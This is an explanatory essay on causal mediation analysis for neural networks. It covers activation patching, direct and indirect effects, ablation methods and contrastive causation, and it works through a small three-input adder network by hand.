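# Why a neuron can mediate the effect of one input variable and not another

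## Networks as causal graphs, and what it means to mediate

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for working out how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes along a particular path. A variable on that path is a mediator. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed the methods to study people, and since about 2020 researchers have also used them widely on neural networks that process language. In these networks, the cause is a change in the input, the outcome is the network's output, and any internal part, down to a single neuron, could be a mediator.

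Blood-pressure drugs, for example, lower the risk of stroke, presumably by lowering blood pressure, and the trials fit that explanation. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. It found that a 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) cut the risk of stroke by 13%, and that bigger falls brought proportionally bigger reductions in cardiovascular risk. Statins, which lower cholesterol, also prevent strokes. *Statins for the Prevention of Stroke* (Wang and Zhang, 2014) pooled 18 trials and found that the odds of a stroke were about a fifth lower on a statin than on placebo.

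But statins hardly change blood pressure. One meta-analysis, reported in *Lipid, blood pressure and kidney update 2013*, found no substantial effect, and another, cited in *Statin-Induced Nitric Oxide Signaling*, found a drop of about 2 mm Hg. Scaling the 13% down to a 2 mm Hg drop gives a fall in stroke risk of about 5%, very roughly a quarter of what statins achieve. If the first meta-analysis is right, blood pressure accounts for almost none of the reduction.

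So blood pressure mediates the effect of the first drug but little of the effect of the second. High blood pressure is no less dangerous to a patient on statins, but the two drugs differ in how much they change it. The share of the protection that runs through blood pressure therefore depends on the drug.

### Neurons, layers and the graph they form

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of language models, uses "neuron" for one position in such a list and "activation" for the number at that position on a given input.

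A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each token in the prompt, so each neuron has one activation per token. An experimenter therefore has to specify the token at which she measures a neuron.

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In medicine the graph is a hypothesis, but a neural network's computation graph is, as Mueller and colleagues put it, by definition the full causal graph from input to output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines these graphs formally. Every variable has a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the values of the others. An arrow runs from A to B if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing A changes the output of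 B's mechanism.

The "at least one setting" requirement is weak. An arrow from A to B means that A can affect B in some setting, though it may not do so on the input at hand.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In a network, this takes a few lines of code. The program runs as usual up to the chosen neuron, replaces the neuron's computed value with the experimenter's, and then uses the new value to compute everything downstream, without changing anything upstream.

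A doctor cannot give a patient a drug, observe the result, then go back in time and withhold it from the same patient. Statisticians call this obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that it disappears for a network, because researchers can run the same sentence through the same model as often as they like, under any intervention. Geiger and colleagues add that experimenters can measure and set every internal quantity of a network with perfect precision, which people who study the weather or the brain cannot do.

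Even with every weight and activation known, a network's full graph is too large for a person to understand, so researchers look for the few nodes responsible for a particular behaviour.

### Total, indirect and direct effects

Let x be the input an experiment starts from and x' the altered input. The pair of them is the contrast. Let Y(x) be one number read off the output on x, for instance the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Let M be a neuron and M(x) its activation on x. Finally, let Y(x, M(x')) be the output when the network runs on x while the experimenter sets M to the value it takes on x'. Then:

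- Total effect = Y(x') − Y(x)
- Indirect effect = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x)
- Direct effect = Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x)

The total effect is the change in the output when we change the input and let the whole network respond. The indirect effect is the change in the output when we keep the original input but set the neuron to the value it would take under the new input. The direct effect is the change in the output when we change the input but hold the neuron at its original value.

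The term "direct effect" is slightly misleading when M is one neuron out of many thousands. It covers everything that reaches the output without passing through M, and nearly all of that passes through other neurons.

The value written into the neuron is always one it would take on the other input. Setting the neuron to an arbitrary constant such as zero, as researchers do in ablation, measures something different. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model, but they don't have to in other models, where an interaction term can account for the difference.

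An input usually has several variables, which are parts that can change separately, such as three numbers to be added, or the landmark and the language in a question about a city. The effect of variable i is the effect of changing x to x', where the two inputs differ only in variable i. If they differ in two variables, all three quantities are still well defined, but they describe the combined change, and intervening on the neuron can't separate the effects of the two variables.

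### Where the definitions come from

De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation analysis with intermediate confounding*, describe two traditions of mediation analysis. The older one, from the social sciences, uses path diagrams and structural equations. In the more recent one, from epidemiology, researchers define effects by comparing what would happen to the same person under different treatments. The formulas above come from this second tradition.

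Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, wanted to separate the direct effect of an exposure from the part relayed through an intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates their question with the example of people who stop smoking and have fewer heart attacks, where the aim is to find what fraction of the benefit does not come through hypertension. Robins and Greenland's "pure direct effect" is the effect of quitting if hypertension had stayed as it would have been without quitting. They also found that randomising the exposure alone is not enough to separate the two effects without special assumptions, even if every patient receives both treatments in turn.

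The indirect effect was harder to define. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect route, but there is no variable that can be held fixed to block the direct route, so many regarded the indirect effect as having no operational meaning. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, found a way to define it. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug isolates the aspirin route. The resulting outcome is Y(x, M(x')). Pearl renamed Robins and Greenland's direct effect the "natural direct effect" and defined a corresponding natural indirect effect. Both are relative to a reference value of the cause, the x in the formulas above.

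This procedure is nearly impossible to follow in a real patient, because nobody knows how much aspirin an untreated person would have taken under treatment. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions that would let a statistician estimate it. These assumptions are unnecessary for a network, because we can run it on x' and record the activation, which gives us M(x') exactly.

Mueller and colleagues, in the 2024 preprint of their survey, report that experiments forcing individual neurons on or off had begun by 2017 and 2018, and credit Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular in 2020. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, chiefly in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI, and treated the neuron as the mediator, like the aspirin in the earlier example. In one of their examples, the model is given "The nurse said that" and assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and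 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1.

Vig and colleagues report effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, whereas the subtraction used above would give about 13. This scaling keeps a few prompts with extreme ratios from dominating the results. They repeated the analysis with other measures, including plain differences, and report that the findings held. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has when "man" replaces "nurse". They did this for 2,873 such prompts.

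### Activation patching

The operation now goes by the name of activation patching, or interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. With the first prompt as x and the second as x', it goes like this for a single neuron:

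1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output Y(x), say the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the neuron's activation, M(x').
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute from there.
4. Record the new output, Y(x, M(x')), and subtract Y(x).

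The result is the neuron's indirect effect for this change of landmark. The model still favours Rome as strongly as before if the neuron carries none of the difference between the two landmarks, and answers as though the prompt had named the Louvre if the neuron carries all of it. Most patched runs fall between these two extremes. The experimenter then repeats the last two steps for the next neuron, or for a whole layer at a time if the network is large.

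Nothing in the procedure fixes which prompt comes first. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour under study the clean prompt, and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run is noising, and patching clean activations into the corrupted run is denoising. With x as the clean prompt, four runs cover everything:

| The model runs on | The neuron has its value from | Output | What it gives |
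|---|---|---|---|
| clean x | x | Y(x) | the baseline |
| corrupted x' | x' | Y(x') | minus Y(x): the total effect |
| clean x | x' (noising) | Y(x, M(x')) | minus Y(x): the indirect effect of going from x to x' |
| corrupted x' | x (denoising) | Y(x', M(x)) | minus Y(x'): the indirect effect of going back from x' to x; minus Y(x): the direct effect of going from x to x' |

In the last row, one patched run can serve for two different effects because, by a theorem in Pearl's paper, the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. If a denoising patch fully restores the clean output, then the direct effect is zero, meaning that freezing this one neuron would have been enough to cancel the whole change.

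Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a later component C switches on only when both A and B are on, and the corrupted prompt turns both off. Noising A then breaks C, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still off. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A restores C, but noising A has no visible effect while B is still on. The indirect effect of the same neuron on the same pair of prompts can therefore be quite different under noising and denoising.

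Changing the contrast can also change which layers contain the neurons with the largest indirect effects. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "man" or "woman", these neurons were mostly at the bottom of the network, in the word embeddings (the numbers a model first assigns to a word) and the first hidden layer. When they instead replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the indirect effects of the top neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 were spread much more evenly across the layers.

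The network and its weights were the same, but the map of its important neurons looked different. This is weak evidence, because the measured output changed along with the edit, and the singular "they" is hard to tell from the plural. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also changes more than one variable, since it removes both the occupation and the ambiguity about gender.

The formula for the indirect effect contains M, x and x', but people tend to mention only M when they talk about networks, as when they speak of a gender neuron or a neuron that matters for geography. Does an indirect effect belong to the neuron alone, so that someone who has measured it once can apply the result to other inputs, or to the neuron and an input variable together, just as blood pressure's share in preventing strokes depends on the drug?

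## A network that adds three numbers, worked through

In a post on causal abstraction (the study of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network does inside), the Stanford AI Lab describes a network that adds three numbers and is small enough to work out by hand. It has three inputs, one output and, between them, three hidden neurons. One hidden neuron may hold the sum of the first two numbers, another may hold the third number, and the last may do nothing.

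The post gives no weights, which are the numbers a network multiplies each value by before adding it into the next one. It also swaps all three inputs at once, so it never isolates the effect of one of them. The following weights fit its description:

- H1 = x1 + x2
- H2 = x3
- H3 = x1 − x3
- output y = H1 + H2

The two inputs compared below, (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), and the result of patching between them come from the post. This report adds the weights, the formula for H3 and the changes to single inputs. H3's outgoing weight is zero, so any formula for H3 would leave the sums correct. The one used here makes H3 respond to x1, which matters later.

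### Changing one number at a time

On the input (1, 3, 5), H1 is 4, H2 is 5, H3 is −4 and the output is 9. Changing x1 from 1 to 4, with the other two inputs fixed, raises the output to 12, so the total effect is 3.

To find out how much of this passes through H1, we run the network on (1, 3, 5) again but overwrite H1 with 7, its value on the new input. The output is 7 + 5 = 12, so the indirect effect is also 3. To find the direct effect, we run the network on (4, 3, 5) but hold H1 at its old value of 4. The output is 4 + 5 = 9, the same as before x1 changed, so the direct effect is zero.

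*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, journal version) calls part of a network a complete mediator when the indirect effect through it equals the total effect. By that standard, H1 completely mediates the effect of x1.

If we return to (1, 3, 5) and change x3 from 5 to 6, the output rises to 10, a total effect of 1. H1 adds only x1 and x2, so it is still 4. Patching H1 replaces a 4 with a 4 and leaves the output at 9, so the indirect effect through H1 is zero. Patching H2 instead replaces a 5 with a 6 and gives 10, so the whole effect of x3 passes through H2.

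These are the activations on every input used so far, along with two more:

| Input | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5) | 4 | 5 | −4 | 9 |
| (4, 3, 5) | 7 | 5 | −1 | 12 |
| (1, 5, 5) | 6 | 5 | −4 | 11 |
| (1, 3, 6) | 4 | 6 | −5 | 10 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | −2 | 15 |

And these are the effects, always starting from (1, 3, 5):

| What changes | Total effect | Through H1 | Through H2 | Through H3 |
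|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, from 1 to 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, from 3 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, from 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Even in a network this simple, a neuron's indirect effect depends on which input variable changes, so no single number in the H1 column can serve as the indirect effect of H1. Someone who changed only x1 would correctly rank H1 as the most important neuron in the network, while someone who changed only x3 would correctly rank it level with H3, which does nothing.

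### Changing all three numbers at once

The last row of the table is the Stanford AI Lab's own experiment. It takes the value of H1 on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and writes it into the run on (1, 3, 5). The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. The lab treats this result as evidence that H1 represents the sum of the first two numbers. How large an effect H1 has is a separate question.

The output of 14 is 5 more than the original 9, while the total effect is 6. The remaining 1 comes from x3 through H2, bypassing H1. Running the network on (4, 5, 6) with H1 held at 4 confirms this, because the output is 4 + 6 = 10, which is 1 more than the original.

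Of the 5 that passes through H1, x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes 2. We know this from the rows above, where each input changed alone. We couldn't work it out from the patched run alone, because H1 holds only a sum. If the second input had been (6, 3, 5), which differs from (1, 3, 5) only in x1, H1 would still have been 9 and the patched output 14, but all 5 would have come from x1. With (1, 8, 5), H1 and the patched output would again have been the same, but all 5 would have come from x2.

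Changing two inputs at once can hide their effects completely. On (4, 0, 5), x1 is 3 higher than before and x2 is 3 lower, so H1 is still 4 and patching it doesn't change the output. Either change alone would have moved the output by 3, entirely through H1.

When an experiment changes several variables, the percentage of the effect that passes through a neuron depends partly on the inputs the experimenter chose. In the change from (1, 3, 5) to (4, 5, 6), H1 carries five sixths of the effect, or about 83%. But if we go from (1, 3, 5) to (2, 3, 14) instead, x1 rises by 1 and x3 by 9. The total effect is 10, of which 1 passes through H1, so its share is 10%. An experimenter can get any share from 0% to 100% by choosing how far to move each number.

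The indirect effect also depends on the starting input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier version of the same example, in which the network runs on (1, 2, 3) and receives the patch from (4, 5, 6). The patch again sets the neuron to 9, and the output goes from 6 to 12. The indirect effect is now 6 instead of 5 because x2 starts at 2 instead of 3. The total effect is 9, and the remaining 3 again comes from x3.

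Reversing the patch does not change the size of the effect in this network. If we run the network on (4, 5, 6) but replace H1's value with 4, its value on (1, 3, 5), the output falls from 15 to 10, a change of −5. Noising and denoising gave different results in the earlier example of a component that switches on only when two others are on, but that component was not linear.

### The product rule

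We didn't need these runs, because we can calculate every indirect effect in a linear network from its weights. In such a network, every neuron, and the output, is a weighted sum of the values before it, possibly plus a constant.

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let a be the weight from input i to neuron j, let w be the weight from neuron j to the output, and let Δ be the change in input i. Then:

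1. Neuron j changes by a × Δ, because the other terms in its sum stay the same.
2. The patch writes this change into neuron j and leaves all the other neurons at their old values.
3. The output therefore changes by w times the change in neuron j.

So the rule is:

**Indirect effect of input i through neuron j = a × w × Δ**

Constants drop out because an effect is a difference between two outputs, and the constants are the same in both. For x1 and H1, the rule gives 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, as in the table. If several inputs change together, we add their separate products, as in 3 + 2 = 5. The total effect of one input is the sum of its products over all the neurons in the layer, provided that no connection skips the layer.

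The rule depends on the change in the input, but not on its starting value or on the other inputs. Raising x1 by 3 sends 3 through H1 whether the network starts from (1, 3, 5) or from (100, −20, 7). Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, calls this property effect homogeneity. He notes that in a study of people it would mean that everyone reacts equally to a treatment, which is often false.

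The patch from (4, 5, 6) had a larger effect on (1, 2, 3) than on (1, 3, 5) only because x2 increased by 3 instead of 2. In a linear network, the size of an input's change affects the size of its indirect effect, but not the share of its total effect that passes through each neuron. That share depends on which input variable we change. This is true even in a network that only adds, so the dependence doesn't require the complicated functions inside modern networks.

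Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, traces the technique of multiplying along a path to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 found a way to calculate how strongly two variables vary together by multiplying the coefficients along each path between them and adding the products. In the simplest case, where X affects Z with coefficient α and Z affects Y with coefficient β, the effect of X on Y is αβ.

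Medical researchers call the same idea the "product of coefficients". *Modeling the underlying biological processes in Alzheimer's disease* explains that, with a single mediator, the mediated effect equals the variable's effect on the mediator times the mediator's effect on the outcome. Researchers who study patients have to estimate both numbers by regression, but in a network we can read the weights directly.

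In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so researchers can also find the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. *Methods for Modeling Autocorrelation and Handling Missing Data in Mediation Analysis* presents this method alongside the product method.

A network with more layers may have many paths from an input to the output through the same neuron. We then multiply the weights along each path and add the products, using the formula in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023). Suppose H1 no longer feeds the output directly but feeds two later neurons with weights 2 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 0.25 and 0.5. The two paths contribute 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1. H1 has the same influence on the output as before, so a rise of 3 in x1 still raises the output by 3 through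 H1.

How much of x1's effect passes through H1 depends only on the product of the weight from x1 into H1 and the weight out of H1. If we double the weights into H1 and halve the weight out of it, H1's activation changes by 6 instead of 3 when x1 goes from 1 to 4, but the output still changes by 3. A neuron's activation can therefore change a lot between two inputs without the neuron mediating much of the effect.

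The definitions of total, direct and indirect effect don't require a linear network. Pearl points out that his general definitions yield the standard path coefficients in linear models but different formulas in nonlinear ones. Language models are nonlinear, so an experimenter has to run the patched network instead of just multiplying weights together.

### Two ways to get zero

A product is zero if any of its factors is zero. Even when the input changes, an indirect effect in our network can be zero for two reasons.

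The neuron may not respond to the variable. For example, H1 does not respond to x3 because the weight from x3 to H1 is zero. Changing x3 leaves H1 at 4, so the patch does not change H1's value.

The output may also fail to respond to the neuron, as with H3 and x1. When x1 goes from 1 to 4, H3 goes from −4 to −1, as large a change as in H1. Patching H3 writes a new value into the network, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the output stays at 9.

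By Geiger and colleagues' definition of a causal graph, each zero weight means a missing arrow. H1 doesn't depend on x3 for any setting of x1 and x2, so there is no arrow from x3 to H1. For the same reason, there is no arrow from H3 to the output. One variable can affect another only through an unbroken chain of arrows.

Patching the neuron leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so to tell them apart we can compare the neuron's activations on the two inputs, which we have to record for the patch anyway. If the activations are the same, the experiment has not tested whether the output responds to the neuron. If they differ, the output doesn't respond to that particular change in the neuron, at least with everything else as it is on the original input.

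H1 has no indirect effect when we change x3 but a large one when we change x1, so it would be a mistake to rule it out after testing only x3. H3's outgoing weight is zero, so no change to the inputs will give it an indirect effect.

The same reasoning applies if H3's outgoing weight is small rather than exactly zero. If it were 0.01, the network would no longer add perfectly, and a rise of 3 in x1 would raise the output by 0.03 through H3. H3 would mediate about 1% of the effect of x1 and H1 the other 99%, even though both activations change by the same amount. In larger networks, a neuron can also mediate none of a variable's effect because paths cancel each other out, even when no weight is zero.

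### Encoding a variable without mediating it

H3 contains information about x1, and anyone who knows x3 can work out x1 exactly from H3. Yet H3 mediates none of x1's effect on the output. A neuron can therefore encode a variable, in the sense that we can recover something about the variable from its activation, without mediating that variable's effect.

This matters because one of the most common ways to study a network is to look for the variables its neurons encode. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict one of these variables from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the variable. But a probe reads the activations without changing them, so it can't show whether the rest of the network uses them.

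This can be badly misleading in our network. Suppose we draw each of the three inputs independently and at random from the digits 0 to 9. A linear probe trained to predict x1 from H1 alone can account for half of the variance in x1, because H1 is x1 plus another digit that varies just as much. A probe trained on H3 alone can also account for half, because H3 is x1 minus such a digit. The two neurons get the same score, although one mediates the whole effect of x1 and the other mediates none of it.

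The probe does even better with H2 and H3 together. It can predict x1 perfectly, because H2 + H3 = x3 + x1 − x3 = x1. Yet these two neurons play no part in x1's effect on the output. H1 mediates all of that effect, even though we can't always recover x1 from its activation. For example, H1 is 4 on both (1, 3, 5) and (4, 0, 5), so x1 could be 1 or 4. A neuron has to respond to a variable to mediate its effect, but the variable's value doesn't have to be recoverable from the neuron's activation.

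Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a different adder to make the same point about probes. Its three hidden neurons compute x1 + x2, x1 + x2 + x3, and x3. Only the middle neuron, which already holds the full sum, has a nonzero outgoing weight, so by the product rule it mediates the whole effect of all three inputs. The other two neurons have no effect on the output, even though a probe can read x1 + x2 perfectly from the first and x3 perfectly from the last. Someone who saw only the probe results might naturally conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third aside and then combines them.

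The first neuron of that network and our H1 both compute x1 + x2, and both networks output the correct sum for every input. Yet H1 mediates the entire effect of x1, while its counterpart mediates none of it. We therefore can't tell whether a neuron is a mediator just from what it computes and what the network outputs. We also need to know what happens downstream of the neuron, which we can learn from the weights or by patching it.

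A probe can also succeed when the neuron doesn't respond to the variable at all. Suppose the third number in every example we collect is the sum of the first two, as in (1, 3, 4) and (2, 5, 7). H1 then always equals x3, and a probe trained on these examples will predict x3 from H1 without error. But H1 has no connection to x3, so if we change x3 alone, from (1, 3, 4) to (1, 3, 6), H1 stays at 4 and the probe still predicts 4. Changing one variable while holding the others fixed reveals that the match came from how we chose the examples.

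## The effect of a neuron and the effect through a neuron

If we set H1 to zero while the adder runs on (1, 3, 5), the output falls from 9 to 5. This fall of 4 is the effect *of* H1, meaning how much the output changes when we change the neuron itself. The effect of x3 *through* H1 is the part of x3's effect on the output that passes through the neuron. It is zero, because H1 stays at 4 whatever x3 is.

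The effect of a neuron and the effect through a neuron are easy to confuse because the experiments that measure them are almost the same. In both, we run the network on x, overwrite the neuron with some value m, and measure how much the output changes. We can choose any m to measure the effect of the neuron, but to measure the effect of a variable through the neuron, we have to use M(x'), the value the neuron takes when that variable changes. Every indirect effect is therefore also an effect of the neuron, for one particular replacement value. But most effects of a neuron are not the indirect effect of a given variable. For example, setting H1 to zero does not measure an indirect effect of x3, because no change to x3 makes H1 zero on this input.

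### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers ablate a neuron to remove the information it carries. The next layer still needs a number to compute with, so they have to choose a replacement value, and each choice depends on an assumption about what it means for the neuron to be absent.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, on the assumption that 0 means "off". Mueller and colleagues object that 0 has no inherent meaning in an activation. A neuron's default value may be something else, and 0 may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. For example, if we add a fourth hidden neuron to the adder, H4, which always equals 10, and subtract 10 at the output, the network still adds correctly. Zeroing H4 lowers the output by 10 on every input, more than zeroing H1 does on (1, 3, 5). But H4 never changes, so it can't mediate the effect of any variable.

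Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled than zero ablation. For instance, it leaves H4 at 10 and so correctly shows no effect. But the experimenter has to decide which inputs to average over, such as examples of one task or general text. The average may also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half.

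If the adder's inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the mean of H1 is 9. Mean ablation on (1, 3, 5) therefore raises the output by 5, whereas zero ablation lowered it by 4. The results differ in sign because H1's value of 4 is above zero but below its mean.

Resampling ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. Mueller and colleagues describe it as a mean ablation with a sample of one. The replacement is at least a value the neuron really takes, but the result depends on the draw. Drawing (7, 8, 2) changes H1 to 15 and raises the output by 11, while drawing (0, 4, 9) leaves H1 at 4 and the output unchanged. Researchers can average the results over many draws. In the adder, this average approaches the mean-ablation result, but in a nonlinear network the two can differ.

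Resampling is also a form of activation patching, with a random input as x'. A random input usually differs from x in every variable, so we can't tell from the result which of them the neuron responds to.

The next table shows how far the output moves from 9 when we replace one neuron at a time on (1, 3, 5):

| Replacement value | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | −4 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
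| mean over random digits | +5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| value on a random input, (7, 8, 2) | +11 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| value on (4, 3, 5), where only x1 differs | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| value on (1, 3, 6), where only x3 differs | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, H4 appears to be the most important neuron and H1 the least important of the three that have any effect. Under mean ablation, H1 appears to be by far the most important. Only the last two rows measure the effect of a single input variable through each neuron.

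Mueller and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of precision and recall. Ablation has high recall, which means it finds most of the components that matter to a task in any way. Patching from a carefully matched input has high precision but lower recall, because it finds only the components that respond to the chosen difference.

Their example is subject–verb agreement, where a model has to prefer "is" after "The key" and "are" after "The keys". Ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make the model less likely to choose "is" in a sentence about a dog. But if that neuron responds equally to "dog" and "dogs", it mediates none of the effect of changing the noun from singular to plural. A researcher who relied on ablation could easily mistake it for a neuron that tracks grammatical number.

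Ablation is still better for some purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting neurons needs to know whether anything in a neuron is necessary, and doesn't much care which variable it carries.

### Why a mediated effect depends on the variable

The adder gave H1 a different indirect effect for each input. The general argument behind this has three premises:

1. An effect is a difference in the output between two states of a cause.
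2. How much of that effect passes through a neuron depends on how the neuron's activation differs between the two states. If the activation is the same in both, nothing passes through.
3. This difference in activation varies with the cause we choose. H1 moves when x1 changes, for example, but not when x3 does.

It follows that no single number is *the* mediated effect of H1. The number describes the neuron and a contrast together.

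The first premise is true by definition, since every total, direct or indirect effect is one output minus another. The second follows from the formula for the indirect effect, Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x). For a fixed network and starting input, only M(x'), the neuron's value on the new input, can vary. In a nonlinear network, doubling the change in the neuron need not double the indirect effect, but if the neuron doesn't change, the indirect effect is always zero.

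The third premise holds in some networks and not in others. In the adder that Geiger, Lu and colleagues built to make their point about probes, one neuron holds the sum of all three inputs and is the only one connected to the output. It carries 100% of the effect of each input, so a single percentage holds for every variable. A neuron with no route to the output also has a single percentage, because it carries 0% of the effect of every input. But we know these percentages only because we have read the weights. Someone who had tested only x1 would find 100% for both the adder's neuron and our H1, and couldn't tell which one also carries the effect of x3.

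### Contrastive causation

Philosophers have had a similar argument about causes in general. The usual view is that causation relates a cause c to an effect e. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three alternatives that add a contrast. In the first, inspired by Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation, c causes e *rather than e\**. In the second, based on Christopher Hitchcock's work, c *rather than c\** causes e. Jonathan Schaffer combines the two, so that c *rather than c\** causes e *rather than e\**.

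*A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1993) discusses an example from Paul Humphreys. Patients with a disease receive a placebo, a moderate dose of a drug or a strong dose, and their chances of recovery are 20%, 40% and 90% respectively. According to a standard theory, a cause makes its effect more likely than it would be without the cause. Patients who don't get a moderate dose get either a placebo or a strong dose, and if the two are equally common, their average chance of recovery is 55%. This is higher than 40%, so the theory implies that a moderate dose prevents recovery.

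The answer reverses if there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses, because the average then drops below 40%. Hitchcock finds this absurd, since whether the drug works should depend on chemistry and physiology, not on how many other patients get a placebo. The difficulty disappears once we state what the moderate dose is being compared with. It raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% compared with a placebo, and lowers it from 90% to 40% compared with a strong dose.

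H1 is like the moderate dose. Its value of 4 makes the output higher than 0 would and lower than 9 would, so zero and mean ablation gave results with opposite signs.

In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), Schaffer defends the version with a contrast on both sides, in which c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. A typical patching experiment already fits this form. When researchers change the landmark in a prompt and measure the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", they are testing whether the Louvre rather than the Colosseum makes the model answer Paris rather than Rome.

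Courts also have to choose a replacement for the cause. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that liability cases compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully, rather than just asking what would have happened without the cause. If a speeding driver hits someone, the court asks whether the accident would have happened at the legal speed, not whether it would have happened if the driver had stayed at home. The replacement value in an ablation corresponds to driving at the legal speed, but researchers have no comparable rule for choosing it.

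Defenders of the usual view deny that causation is contrastive. They hold that whether c causes e doesn't depend on which alternatives people have in mind. The argument about neurons holds on either view. Even if there is a plain yes or no answer to whether a neuron helps cause the output, we have to compare two inputs to say how *much* of an effect passes through it.

A talk also titled *Contrastive Causation* (2015) raises a more practical problem. In all but the simplest cases, contrasts solve the puzzles about causation only if we can say which contrasts are admissible, and the context of a causal claim determines that. The talk concludes that contrasts are redundant once we have spelled out the context. In a patching experiment, the researcher writes out both inputs in full, so the contrast she used is clear. Whether it was a sensible one to test still depends on what she wants to know.

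A vague contrast can also leave a causal claim poorly defined. *Causation and contrast classes* treats the alternative to a cause as a class of possible events, and concludes that causation is well defined only if all of them or none of them would make the relevant difference. "H1 is 4 rather than something else" fails this test because some of the other values would raise the output and others would lower it. Resampling ablation draws from such a mixed class. The draw of (7, 8, 2) raised the output by 11, but a draw of (0, 1, 9) would lower it by 3.

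Causation is still objective even though a neuron can mediate the effect of one variable and not another. It is an objective fact that H1 carries all of x1's effect and none of x3's. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) questions whether there is a single relation that can be called "the causal relation", because events can be connected in many different ways. It does not dispute that there are objective facts about those connections.

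### Ablation, weights and averages

There are at least three ways one might still hope to give each neuron a single number.

Ablation doesn't require us to choose an input variable. We run the network on one input, remove the neuron and record how much the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value, as the table showed, and on the input. Zeroing H1 lowers the output by 4 on (1, 3, 5), by 9 on (4, 5, 6) and not at all on (0, 0, 5). Even if everyone agreed on a replacement value and a set of inputs, ablation would measure the effect of the neuron, not of any variable through it.

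We can use ablation to learn about a variable if we compare the outputs on two inputs. With H1 held at zero, the adder outputs 5 on (1, 3, 5) and 6 on (1, 3, 6), so x3 still has its full effect of 1. The output on (4, 3, 5) is also 5, so x1 has lost its whole effect of 3. Holding the neuron at zero in both runs gives the same answer here as holding it at its original value, because the adder is linear. In other networks the answers can differ.

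The weights fix a neuron's function, so H1 computes x1 + x2 in every experiment. All the different indirect effects follow from this one function, because it gives different numbers for different changes. The size of an effect depends on the values before and after the change, just as how far a walker climbs on a hill depends on where she starts and stops.

The rule for H1 is only a few symbols long, but a neuron deep inside a language model may depend on every earlier token through many layers of computation. Nobody can write such a neuron's function in a readable form, so researchers learn about it by testing one contrast after another.

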